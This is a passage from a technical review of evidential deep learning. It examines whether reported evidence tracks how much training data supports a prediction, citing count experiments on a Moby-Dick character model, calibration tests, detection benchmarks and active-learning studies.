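The first column of percentages partly supports the evidential reading. The evidential network usually reported less uncertainty when it had more data, and on CIFAR-10 it was much more reliable in this than the ensemble. Almost all the methods failed the model-size requirement, so that failure does not count against evidential networks specifically. The exception was an ensemble that Fellaji and colleagues designed themselves, in which each member is slightly biased towards a different class. It met both requirements at least 96% of the time, because its members are designed to disagree until the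 data outweigh their biases.

The percentages show the direction of each change but not its size. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, the mutual information reported by evidential networks stayed almost constant as the training set grew, although test accuracy improved. A small but steady decline would count as a success in the table and look nearly flat on a graph, so the two findings may be compatible.

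More data also makes a classifier more accurate and usually more confident, and it increases the number of updates if the number of epochs is fixed. Either change could reduce the reported uncertainty even if the evidence did not track how well the data support each prediction. A more demanding test would compare inputs on which a single trained network is equally confident, some common in the training data and some rare.

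### Counting contexts in a novel

Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, ran such a test on the text of *Moby-Dick*. A small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicted the next character from the previous eight. The training text was the first 110 chapters, about a million characters, which contain 511,526 different eight-character contexts. Wang used the exact number of times each context occurs as the measure of support.

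The main analysis covered contexts that occur at least twice and are followed by the same character at least 90% of the time. This excludes most ambiguous contexts, where a network might report low evidence because of noise.

A network can appear to track the counts simply by being more confident about common contexts. Class probabilities already capture this confidence, so evidence has to add information beyond it. Wang therefore ranked the contexts by concentration and by count, removed from both rankings what the network's top probability and entropy could predict, and correlated the remainders. Concentration had correlated strongly with the counts in an earlier pilot, but the correlation fell to about zero after Wang added shared linguistic structure and controlled for confidence.

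The second check used matched pairs of contexts. In each pair, one context occurs at most twice and the other at least 20 times, but an ordinary softmax model predicts the same next character for both, with top probabilities within 0.01 of each other and entropies that differ by less than 0.05. Wang measured how often the more common context received the higher concentration, which would happen half the time by chance.

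### Why evidence follows confidence in the standard design

The standard evidential design adds one to the evidence for each class. With $K$ possible characters, the parameters of the $K-1$ less likely ones therefore sum to at least $K-1$, so the highest probability cannot exceed

$$1 - \frac{K-1}{S}$$

Wang's text has 48 different characters. To predict one of them with 99% probability, the concentration must be at least 47/0.01 = 4,700, which means at least 4,652 units of evidence. If a context occurs twice in the training text and the same letter follows both times, counting would give two units of evidence, a concentration of 50 and a probability of only 3/50, or 6%, for that letter. A network that has learned English spelling may be right to assign that letter 99% probability, but to do so it has to report thousands of units of evidence.

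To remove this constraint, Wang used separate outputs for the mean probabilities and the concentration, so the network could make a confident prediction and still report little evidence. In some versions, he also trained the concentration directly to match the counts, by adding a loss equal to the squared difference between the logarithms of the reported and target concentrations. The target was $S^* = 4.8 + n$ for a context that occurs $n$ times, where 4.8 is the lowest concentration this design allows.

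This added loss never used the counts for a randomly chosen 20% of contexts. The network still learned to predict the next character after them, but it could estimate their support only by generalising from other contexts. All results in the table are averages over five training runs. The correlations use only these held-out contexts (13,616 of them), as do the 204 matched pairs. The last column compares contexts from later chapters, showing how often one that never occurs in the training text had a higher vacuity than one that does. Chance is again 0.5.

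| Training | Design | Partial correlation with count | Matched pairs | Unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | separate | 0.001 | 0.515 | 0.507 |
| Evidential loss | separate | 0.001 | 0.534 | 0.508 |
| Evidential loss | evidence plus one | −0.036 | 0.553 | 0.522 |
| Evidential loss and counts | separate | 0.022 | 0.583 | 0.562 |
| Cross-entropy and counts | separate | 0.201 | 0.822 | 0.772 |

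In the first row, nothing trains the concentration output directly, because cross-entropy depends only on the mean probabilities. Evidential training produced the same correlation as the first row, 0.001. With the standard design, the correlation was consistently slightly negative across the five runs. Wang suggests that once confidence is removed, this design has no independent way to express support.

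The matched pairs don't rule out a weak signal, since the two networks trained only with the evidential loss chose the more common context in 53% and 55% of pairs. But Wang matched the pairs on the softmax model's confidence, so the evidential networks may have been more confident about one context than the other. With only 204 pairs, results this close to 50% could also be chance.

Training on the counts made a large difference. The correlation was 0.201 both for held-out contexts and for those whose counts the network had learned from, and the network ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly. Its vacuity scored 0.772 at identifying unseen contexts, while the softmax model's entropy scored 0.490, no better than chance. Searching a stored index of 50,000 training contexts for the nearest match scored 0.769. A network of this size therefore had the information needed to estimate support, but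 the evidential loss did not train it to report that support.

Wang could not establish how the network generalised to held-out contexts. If it relied on similar contexts, the correlation should have been higher for held-out contexts with close matches in the training data. But the correlation did not rise steadily with the number of shared final characters or with closeness in the softmax model's internal features.

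Combining the evidential loss with the count loss worked poorly at the default weight. In a single run, increasing the weight of the count loss to 10 raised the correlation to 0.133 but reduced next-character accuracy to 33.6%, compared with 48.3% for the network trained with cross-entropy and counts. The evidential loss did not prevent the network from learning the counts, but the two objectives competed.

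### What the learned counts could not do

The count-trained network ranked contexts by support but did not estimate the counts well. On held-out contexts, its typical error in the logarithm of the concentration was 0.575, or a factor of about 1.8. Predicting the same value for every context, the average log target among the supervised contexts, gave a smaller error of 0.304, or a factor of about 1.4. Most of these contexts occur only a few times, so one low value is close to nearly all of them, though it doesn't show which are more common. When Wang gave rare and common contexts equal weight overall, the network's error was 1.030 and the constant's was 1.673.

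Knowing the support did not help find likely mistakes either. Wang sorted the test predictions from least to most uncertain, accepted them one by one in that order, and averaged the error rate over all stopping points, so a lower score is better. Sorting the count-trained network's predictions by entropy gave 0.283, and sorting them by vacuity gave 0.515. A random order would give 0.517 on average, the network's error rate on all test characters, so vacuity barely helped. The best mixture of the two scores, which Wang chose on separate data, gave vacuity a weight of zero.

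The next character can be hard to predict even after a common context. The eight characters " of the ", including the spaces, occur many times in any English novel, but almost any letter could follow them. The next character may also be easy to predict after an unseen context, if that context ends in the middle of a familiar word. In Wang's test text, 56% of the network's errors came after contexts it had seen in training. A designer who wants to pass likely errors to a person therefore needs to know the chance that a prediction is correct, which is different from how much support it has.

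This single-author study covers one novel, one small network design and five training runs. Its evidential loss is the expected log loss with a regulariser, whereas Sensoy and colleagues preferred squared error. An exact count is also a narrow measure of support, since evidence should arguably reflect similar contexts as well as identical ones. Wang partly tested this by also giving credit for contexts that share their final characters, but the correlation for the network trained only with the evidential loss rose to just 0.011. The reported evidence in this experiment cannot be read as a count of training examples, though it may still be linked to some broader kind of similarity.

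### Epistemic calibration

Most datasets have neither repeated training samples nor exact counts of similar inputs. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test that needs only ordinary labels. A two-class model is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs for which it reports the same second-order distribution, the fraction of positive labels equals the mean of that distribution. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which groups inputs by the mean alone. For example, half of all inputs with a reported mean of 0.5 could have positive labels, as ordinary calibration requires, while the fraction is different among those the model reports as especially uncertain.

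Hoarau restates the condition in terms of variance. Let $f$ be the fraction of positive labels in a group, $m$ the reported mean, and $\phi$ a probability drawn from the reported distribution. The average squared distance between $\phi$ and $f$ should equal the reported variance. This appears to test the size of the epistemic uncertainty, but the distance splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\phi)^2\big] = (f-m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\phi)$$

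The reported variance appears on both sides of the condition and cancels, leaving only $f = m$. Suppose half the inputs in a dataset are positive. A network that reports evidence of (0, 0) for every input meets the condition, and so does one that reports (999, 999), although only the first expresses ignorance. Hoarau's criterion can show when the reported spread carries information about the label that the mean lacks, but not whether the spread is the right size.

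Hoarau estimated the error by grouping inputs with similar predictions. On ten two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, dropout and deep ensembles had errors of at most 0.01, while an evidential nearest-neighbour method had errors of 0.08 to 0.09. That method doesn't output a distribution over probabilities, so Hoarau drew samples from a normal distribution, using the method's uncertainty as the variance. He included the result only as an illustration and expected it to be poor. He did not test an evidential neural network, so his experiments provide no evidence about vacuity.

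### What two labels can reveal

Testing the size of epistemic uncertainty requires more than one label per input. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) explains why with two sets of pictures. The first contains only drawings that people see equally often as a vase or as two faces. The second contains equal numbers of clear vases and clear faces, which the classifier has not learned to tell apart. The classifier predicts "vase" with probability 0.5 for every picture, which is correct on average in both sets.

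With one label per picture, half the labels are "vase" in both sets. If two people label each picture independently, they agree on about half of the ambiguous drawings and on all of the clear pictures. Both say "vase" for a quarter of the pictures in the first set and for half of those in the second. Subtracting the square of the average probability gives the variance of the true probabilities:

$$\text{first set: } 0.25 - 0.5^2 = 0, \qquad \text{second set: } 0.5 - 0.5^2 = 0.25$$

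A correct epistemic variance is therefore 0 for the first set and 0.25 for the second. With better training, the classifier could learn to separate the clear pictures, but nobody could predict an individual label for the ambiguous drawings.

Ciosek and colleagues use such pairs of labels to correct a model's reported variance as well as to test it. They deliberately trained an ensemble on only 24 examples, and its reported variance had a correlation of 0.10 with the true variance. After a correction fitted to 20,000 inputs with two labels each, the correlation rose to 0.74. They say the correction would also work for an evidential network, but their experiments don't include one.

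They also simulated a clinic that can refer borderline patients to specialists at a cost. The uncorrected model ranked the patients who would benefit above those who would not, but underestimated the benefit. When the clinic required a predicted net benefit of about 0.06, it referred none of the patients who needed referral. With corrected estimates, its decisions were close to the best possible.

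Two labels per input measure how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that receive the same report. They don't show how much training data supports a prediction, because a model can fail to separate those inputs either for lack of data or because it is too simple. The correction applies only to new inputs from the same source as the double-labelled ones, so it offers no guarantee on unfamiliar inputs.

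### What would support the evidential reading

A sound test needs a measure of support from outside the network, such as a count or repeated training samples. It also needs to compare inputs on which the network is equally confident, since otherwise the evidence may add nothing to the class probabilities. Wang adds that a network trained on support labels should be tested on inputs whose labels were held out. He also recommends comparing the results with a constant and checking whether the evidence improves a decision. Jürgens and colleagues found variation between runs, which is a reason to repeat the training several times as well.

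An experiment could separate the effect of new data from that of longer training. An engineer could train one network on 1,000 photographs of a bird species for 10 epochs and another on 100 of those photographs for 100 epochs, with everything else the same. Both would process 10,000 photographs, counting repeats, but the first would have ten times as many different examples. If evidence measures support, the first network should output clearly more evidence for new photographs on which the two are equally confident. If evidence mainly reflects how long training continued, the difference should be small.

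Another test would compare a common input whose labels split evenly with a rare input whose labels always agree. Under the evidential reading, the common input should receive more evidence, but the optimum of the 2018 loss gives more to the rare one. In the experiment of Jürgens and colleagues, the result would be favourable if the reported spread narrowed at the same rate as the reference as the training set grew, with the regulariser's weight unchanged.

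To support the evidential reading, a network trained only on the text in Wang's experiment would need to rank held-out contexts by support about as well as the count-trained network did. The best evidence for this reading so far is Fellaji and colleagues' finding that reported uncertainty usually falls with more data. That evidence would be considerably stronger if the fall remained after controlling for confidence and the number of updates.

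## Whether a useful ranking of inputs is enough

The count-trained network in Wang's experiment estimated the counts poorly but ranked most held-out pairs correctly. That would be enough for someone who only needs to know which of two inputs has more support. Defenders of evidential networks can make the same case for vacuity. Its value may depend on the regulariser, but many applications use it only to rank inputs.

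### Three uses and their measures

A system that screens out unfamiliar inputs needs a score that is higher for them than for familiar ones. Researchers test this by mixing test images from the training source with images from another dataset. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar images have vacuities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.3 and 0.9. The unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Squaring the vacuities or dividing them by a thousand leaves the AUROC unchanged because their order stays the same.

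Some papers report the AUPR (area under the precision–recall curve) instead. One version accepts images in order of increasing uncertainty and averages the share of accepted images that are familiar. A random order scores roughly the share of familiar images in the mixture, so AUPR scores can be compared only on the same mixture.

In active learning, researchers use the uncertainty score to choose which unlabelled examples to label. They then test whether a model trained on those examples predicts better than one trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples. In deferral, also called selective classification, the system passes the cases with the highest uncertainty scores to a person. Researchers then measure the error rate on the remaining cases, or how well the score separates wrong predictions from correct ones.

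No single score can rank every input correctly for detecting unfamiliar inputs, choosing which inputs to label, and deferring decisions. For example, people might label a common type of drawing "vase" and "faces" equally often. A detector should let the drawing through because it is familiar, and another label for it would teach the network little. But the network will be wrong about half the time, so a deferral system should rank the drawing near the top.

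### One target behind several losses

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* offers an explanation of how an arbitrary amount of evidence can still give a good ranking. It first shows that several evidential losses, which their designers justified in different ways, amount to the same objective. For an example with label $y$, the network's Dirichlet distribution $q_x$ should match a target $t_y$ that has $\nu$ units of evidence for the labelled class and none for the others. The general form is

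$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q_x\,\|\,t_y\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q_{x'}\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]$$

Here $x'$ is an unfamiliar input, and $\gamma$ is zero for methods that train without such inputs. Both targets are explicit in prior networks, an early evidential method. Belief matching is derived from variational inference and posterior networks from a rule for updating beliefs, but both use the first term, with $\nu = 1/\lambda$ for a regulariser of weight $\lambda$. The squared-error loss also fits this form if the label is treated as a noisy Gaussian measurement of the class probabilities, although its target then has no simple formula. Unlike the 2018 loss, this version penalises evidence for every class.

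When an input's labels vary, the network has to compromise between their targets. With a log loss, the best compromise is $\alpha_k = 1 + \nu p_k$, where $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$. The amount of evidence doesn't depend on the number of training examples, as in the solution for Liu and colleagues' objective. This fits the nearly constant epistemic uncertainty observed in the paper.

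The estimate of noise also depends on $\nu$. Evidential methods often measure aleatoric uncertainty by averaging the entropy of the class probabilities over the Dirichlet distribution. For a fair coin, this average should be $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, but at the optimum it is 0.58 for $\nu = 2$, 0.65 for $\nu = 10$ and 0.69 for $\nu = 100$. The aleatoric estimate also changed with the regulariser's weight in the paper's experiments.

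The paper also disputes the 2022 proofs by Bengs and colleagues, arguing that they treat the entropy of a point mass as zero when it should be minus infinity. With the correct value, a divergence penalty of any positive weight rules out a point mass. Evidential uncertainty still does not vanish with unlimited data, because the target keeps the same width.

### Why detection can work without a count

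Detection needs only a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. On familiar inputs, the objective pushes the concentration $S$ towards $K + \nu$. If training includes unfamiliar inputs, the objective pushes their concentration towards $K$.

As *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* points out, energy-based detectors work in almost the same way. They use an ordinary classifier and define an input's energy as the negative logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated scores. Training lowers the energy of familiar inputs and raises that of unfamiliar ones. If Dirichlet parameters replace the exponentiated scores, the energy becomes $-\ln S$. Vacuity is $K/S$, so energy and vacuity rank inputs in the same order. Nobody needs to interpret energy as a number of observations for the detector to work.

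Most evidential methods train without unfamiliar inputs, so the loss sets no target for the evidence on such inputs. A network may still assign them little evidence, because the features that produced high evidence during training are weak or absent. That would explain good benchmark results, including those of Sensoy and colleagues, but it doesn't guarantee low evidence on every kind of unfamiliar input.

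The paper varied the regulariser's weight from 0.1 to 0.0001 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and smaller weights generally improved detection. With ten classes and a log loss, the target concentration is 20 at a weight of 0.1 and 10,010 at a weight of 0.0001. The target vacuity for the same training photograph therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.001. The best setting for detection treats one label as 10,000 observations, so a good AUROC is no evidence that the amount of uncertainty is right.

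### Adding disagreement between models

The paper traces the arbitrary target to the use of a single set of weights. Its remedy, bootstrap distillation, has three steps:

1. Draw several random subsets of the training data and train an ordinary classifier on each.
2. Record the class probabilities that each classifier predicts for every training input.
3. Train one evidential network so that its Dirichlet distribution for each input gives those predictions a high probability density.

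The classifiers supply samples of class probabilities, which ordinary datasets lack, so the amount of evidence can be fitted to the spread of those samples. If their predictions for a two-class input average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and spread has a concentration of 99. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the concentration is about 5. More training data should bring the classifiers' predictions closer together, and in the paper's experiment the distilled network's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew.

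The table shows detection results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, as AUROC percentages with mutual information as the score. Chance is 50.

| Method | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | TinyImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network of 2018 | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| Belief matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Prior network | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Natural posterior network | 17.8 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
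| Ensemble distillation | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

The 2018 method ranks inputs well, which supports the pragmatic case that a useful ranking is enough. Bootstrap distillation improves the ranking only slightly, with an average of 94.9 compared with 94.3 for belief matching, though the paper reports a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100. Bootstrap distillation's main benefit is that the amount of uncertainty responds to the data.

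This benefit requires more computation during training, because each classifier needs its own training run. Detection kept improving as the number of classifiers rose from 5 to 100, especially on CIFAR-100. Prediction still takes a single pass. But the distillation loss uses only training inputs, so the final network has to extrapolate to unfamiliar ones, as an ordinary evidential network does, and may fail to reproduce disagreement that the separate classifiers would have shown.

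The two weakest rows, the prior network and the natural posterior network, are surprising. The prior network was trained with unfamiliar images but was worse at detecting them than most methods that were not, and the paper found that its performance depends heavily on the network architecture. The natural posterior network sets its evidence by estimating how common an input's features were in training, which is close to what the evidential reading requires, but it usually ranked familiar images as more uncertain than unfamiliar ones. Its results were between 54.6 and 69.7 when the score was differential entropy, another summary of the same Dirichlet distributions. The ranking of inputs can therefore depend on which summary an engineer chooses.

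### Is the ranking better than plain confidence?

Any classifier's highest class probability can already be used to rank inputs by confidence, so a separate uncertainty output is useful for ranking only if it ranks them better.

Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, made this comparison in two of their tests. Their network outputs Dirichlet parameters $\alpha$, a set of class probabilities $p$ and an amount $\tau$. Together these describe a mixture of Dirichlet distributions:

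$$\sum_k p_k\, \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha + \tau\,\mathbf{e}_k)$$

The mixture's component for class $k$ gives that class $\tau$ extra units of evidence. For a handwritten digit that could be a 7 or a 9, the mixture can have one peak near each answer, while an ordinary Dirichlet distribution with all parameters above 1 has a single peak between the two answers. The loss is the expected squared error plus a squared error that trains $p$ directly on the label.

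The table gives AUPR percentages. The evidential score is aleatoric uncertainty in the corruption test and epistemic uncertainty in the other tests. Dirty-MNIST combines ordinary digits with ambiguous ones.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Plain confidence | Dropout | 2018 method | Flexible method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | – | 51.4 | 79.1 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | – | 45.6 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
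| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | – | 71.8 | 56.2 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | – | 74.9 | 70.1 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | severely corrupted CIFAR-10 | 75.0 | – | 70.2 | 78.7 |
| Dirty-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 98.1 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 99.8 |

The 2018 method did much better than dropout on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100, where it also classified only 45.9% of test images correctly, compared with 65.9% for dropout. It did worse than plain confidence in both tests that included it, which agrees with the ImageNet benchmark in *probly*. The flexible method had the best score in every row. The CIFAR-10 rows call for some caution because Yoon and Kim took the baseline figures from earlier papers.

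They also tested the method on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others, because a detector can easily mistake a rare class for an unfamiliar one. When the imbalance was the stronger of the two tested, the flexible method scored 62.6 at separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN, compared with 52.0 for the 2018 method and 33.3 for dropout. All three methods scored much lower than they did with balanced classes.

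Part of the flexible method's strength comes from an ordinary classifier. Yoon and Kim prove that the method's class probabilities are a weighted average of an evidential prediction and the softmax output $p$. For finding misclassified Dirty-MNIST images, the flexible method scored 96.2, plain confidence 96.0 and the 2018 method 95.2. A designer who only wants to defer likely errors would therefore gain little from the extra outputs.

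Yoon and Kim also trained on between 500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The flexible method's epistemic uncertainty fell with each increase in the number of images, while that of the 2018 method showed no consistent trend. But their formula for epistemic uncertainty includes the spread of $p$, which shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. With two classes, $\alpha = (1, 1)$ and $\tau = 8$, epistemic uncertainty is 0.34 when $p$ is (0.5, 0.5) and 0.03 when $p$ is (0.99, 0.01), so it can fall more than tenfold without any change in $\alpha$ or $\tau$. The experiment doesn't show whether the fall reflects more support or just greater confidence. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that the method doesn't fully separate the two kinds of uncertainty and still needs external regularisation to control the epistemic part.

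### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, a ranking can fail because it orders inputs by the wrong quantity. The two bus routes from earlier rank equally by variance, but more labels would help only on the route where journeys always take 33 minutes.

In *CAAL*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on properties of airborne particles, which take a lot of resources to measure or simulate. Their main task was to predict how evenly chemical species are spread across the particles in the air. They began with 100 labelled simulation scenarios and added 600 more, in 20 rounds of 30. They scored the remaining scenarios with an ensemble of networks, using the average predicted variance to estimate noise and the disagreement between predicted means to estimate ignorance.

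Their own rule multiplies the two after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 across the unlabelled scenarios:

$$\text{score} = \text{disagreement} \times (1 - \text{noise})^{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the value they used, it favours scenarios on which the networks disagree but predict little noise. The table gives the best test $R^2$, which is the share of the target's variation that the predictions explain. In the middle column, squared error trains the prediction and a separate loss trains the variance, so a high variance cannot reduce an example's influence on the prediction.

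| Scenarios chosen by | Separate losses | Gaussian loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted noise | 0.618 | 0.622 |
| Highest predicted noise | 0.704 | 0.697 |
| Random choice | 0.731 | 0.730 |
| Highest disagreement | 0.737 | 0.721 |
| Combined rule | 0.762 | 0.730 |

Learned variance was a poor guide to which scenarios to label. With either loss, choosing the scenarios with the highest variance did worse than choosing at random, and choosing those with the lowest did even worse. Using variance to correct disagreement worked better, but only with separate losses. With the plain Gaussian loss, the combined rule did no better than choosing at random.

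On two further targets, choosing the inputs with the highest predicted noise did worse than random choice for soot measurements from Beijing (0.715 against 0.723) and better for an optical property of the simulated particles (0.703 against 0.692).

These differences may not be reliable. Jiang and colleagues report the best test score from any round, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate, and they do not report how much scores vary between repeated runs. Training on all the labelled scenarios gave an $R^2$ of 0.697, lower than training on a smaller, randomly chosen set. This is odd if more data should help, and suggests that gaps of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

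The combined rule also needs more than a correct ranking for each kind of uncertainty. Suppose one scenario has a disagreement of 0.9 and noise of 0.6, and another has 0.5 and 0.1. Their scores are 0.36 and 0.45, so the rule picks the second. Squaring the noise values keeps their order but changes the scores to 0.58 and 0.50, so the rule picks the first. The sizes of the values therefore matter when a system combines two kinds of uncertainty, even if it only outputs a ranking.

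### Evidential learning as an open heuristic

Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, use evidential learning while accepting the critics' main point. They model the probability of a click on a search result as the probability that the user looks at its position times the probability that the item there is attractive. A click rate of 0.4 could mean that users look half the time and find the item attractive 80% of the time, or the reverse. Single estimates of the two probabilities hide this ambiguity, so the model outputs a Beta distribution for each.

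Training maximises the likelihood of the clicks, averaged over these distributions. A point mass on the best-fitting probabilities is optimal, as it is for the unregularised losses that Bengs and colleagues studied. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis acknowledge this and follow *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* in treating the method as a heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty. They describe stopping training early and adding a regulariser that rewards entropy as ways to keep the distributions from collapsing to points. Their main experiments use no regulariser and run for 1,500 epochs.

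They simulated clicks for 100,000 searches on each of two standard ranking datasets, so they knew the true probabilities. Over 15 runs, the evidential model predicted test clicks better than an ordinary click model. It converged in about 100 epochs, whereas the ordinary model had not converged after 1,200. They suspect that starting from nearly flat distributions helped, which would be a training benefit even if the final widths were wrong.

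A separate experiment varied the regulariser's weight. Weights up to 0.001 lowered the model's average confidence in its attractiveness estimates without meaningfully reducing predictive accuracy, while a weight of 0.25 made the distributions too wide to be useful. Within the lower range, models with different levels of confidence fit the clicks about equally well, so the clicks do not determine how wide the distributions should be.

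Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis test predictions of how many clicks a new ranking of search results would get before anyone deploys it, and the width of the predicted distribution matters for that decision. Suppose the current ranking gets 1.0 clicks per search and the model predicts 1.1 for a new one. A company could reasonably switch if the standard deviation is 0.02, but should run a trial first if it is 0.3. Most of the predicted distributions put substantial probability near the true value, but a few were clearly misplaced. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis judged the distributions by eye, and they say that no objective test of such distributions exists. However, counting how often a 90% interval contains the true value in a simulation would at least test whether the widths are useful for deciding when to switch.

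### When a decision needs an amount

A ranking is enough when something else fixes how many inputs to select. A hospital whose specialists can review 50 scans a day can send them the 50 most uncertain, and a laboratory with money for 30 simulations can run the 30 with the highest uncertainty. A detector of unfamiliar images can also work even if its scores have no meaningful scale, because an engineer can set the threshold so that 5% of held-out familiar images exceed it. This controls the rate of false alarms but not the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses.

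The threshold has to be set again after any change to the training. A vacuity threshold of 0.6 might suit a network trained with a regulariser weight of 0.1, but with a weight of 0.0001 the same threshold could accept nearly every image, even if the new network ranks them better.

When the number of cases to defer depends on weighing the harm of mistakes against the staff time spent on reviews, the system needs a probability of error. Suppose a review takes 5 units of staff time and a mistake is as bad as losing 100 units. The system should then defer every case with more than a 5% chance of error. A network that reports a tenth of the true chance would report 2% for a case with a 20% chance of error, and so would keep it. Even with a perfect ranking, it would defer too few cases, as happened in the simulated clinic of Ciosek and colleagues.

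Held-out labels can often correct this. An engineer can group held-out cases by score, measure the error rate in each group and use those rates in place of the scores. But the rates apply only to inputs from the same source as the held-out cases. The correction also can't fix a score that is only weakly related to errors, such as vacuity in Wang's deferral test.

Measured error rates don't show how much of the error more data would remove. A laboratory needs to know this when deciding whether to stop buying labels. A ranking isn't enough, because some example always comes first, even when no label is worth its price. The laboratory could estimate the reduction by training on increasing portions of the data it already has and measuring how much the held-out error falls.
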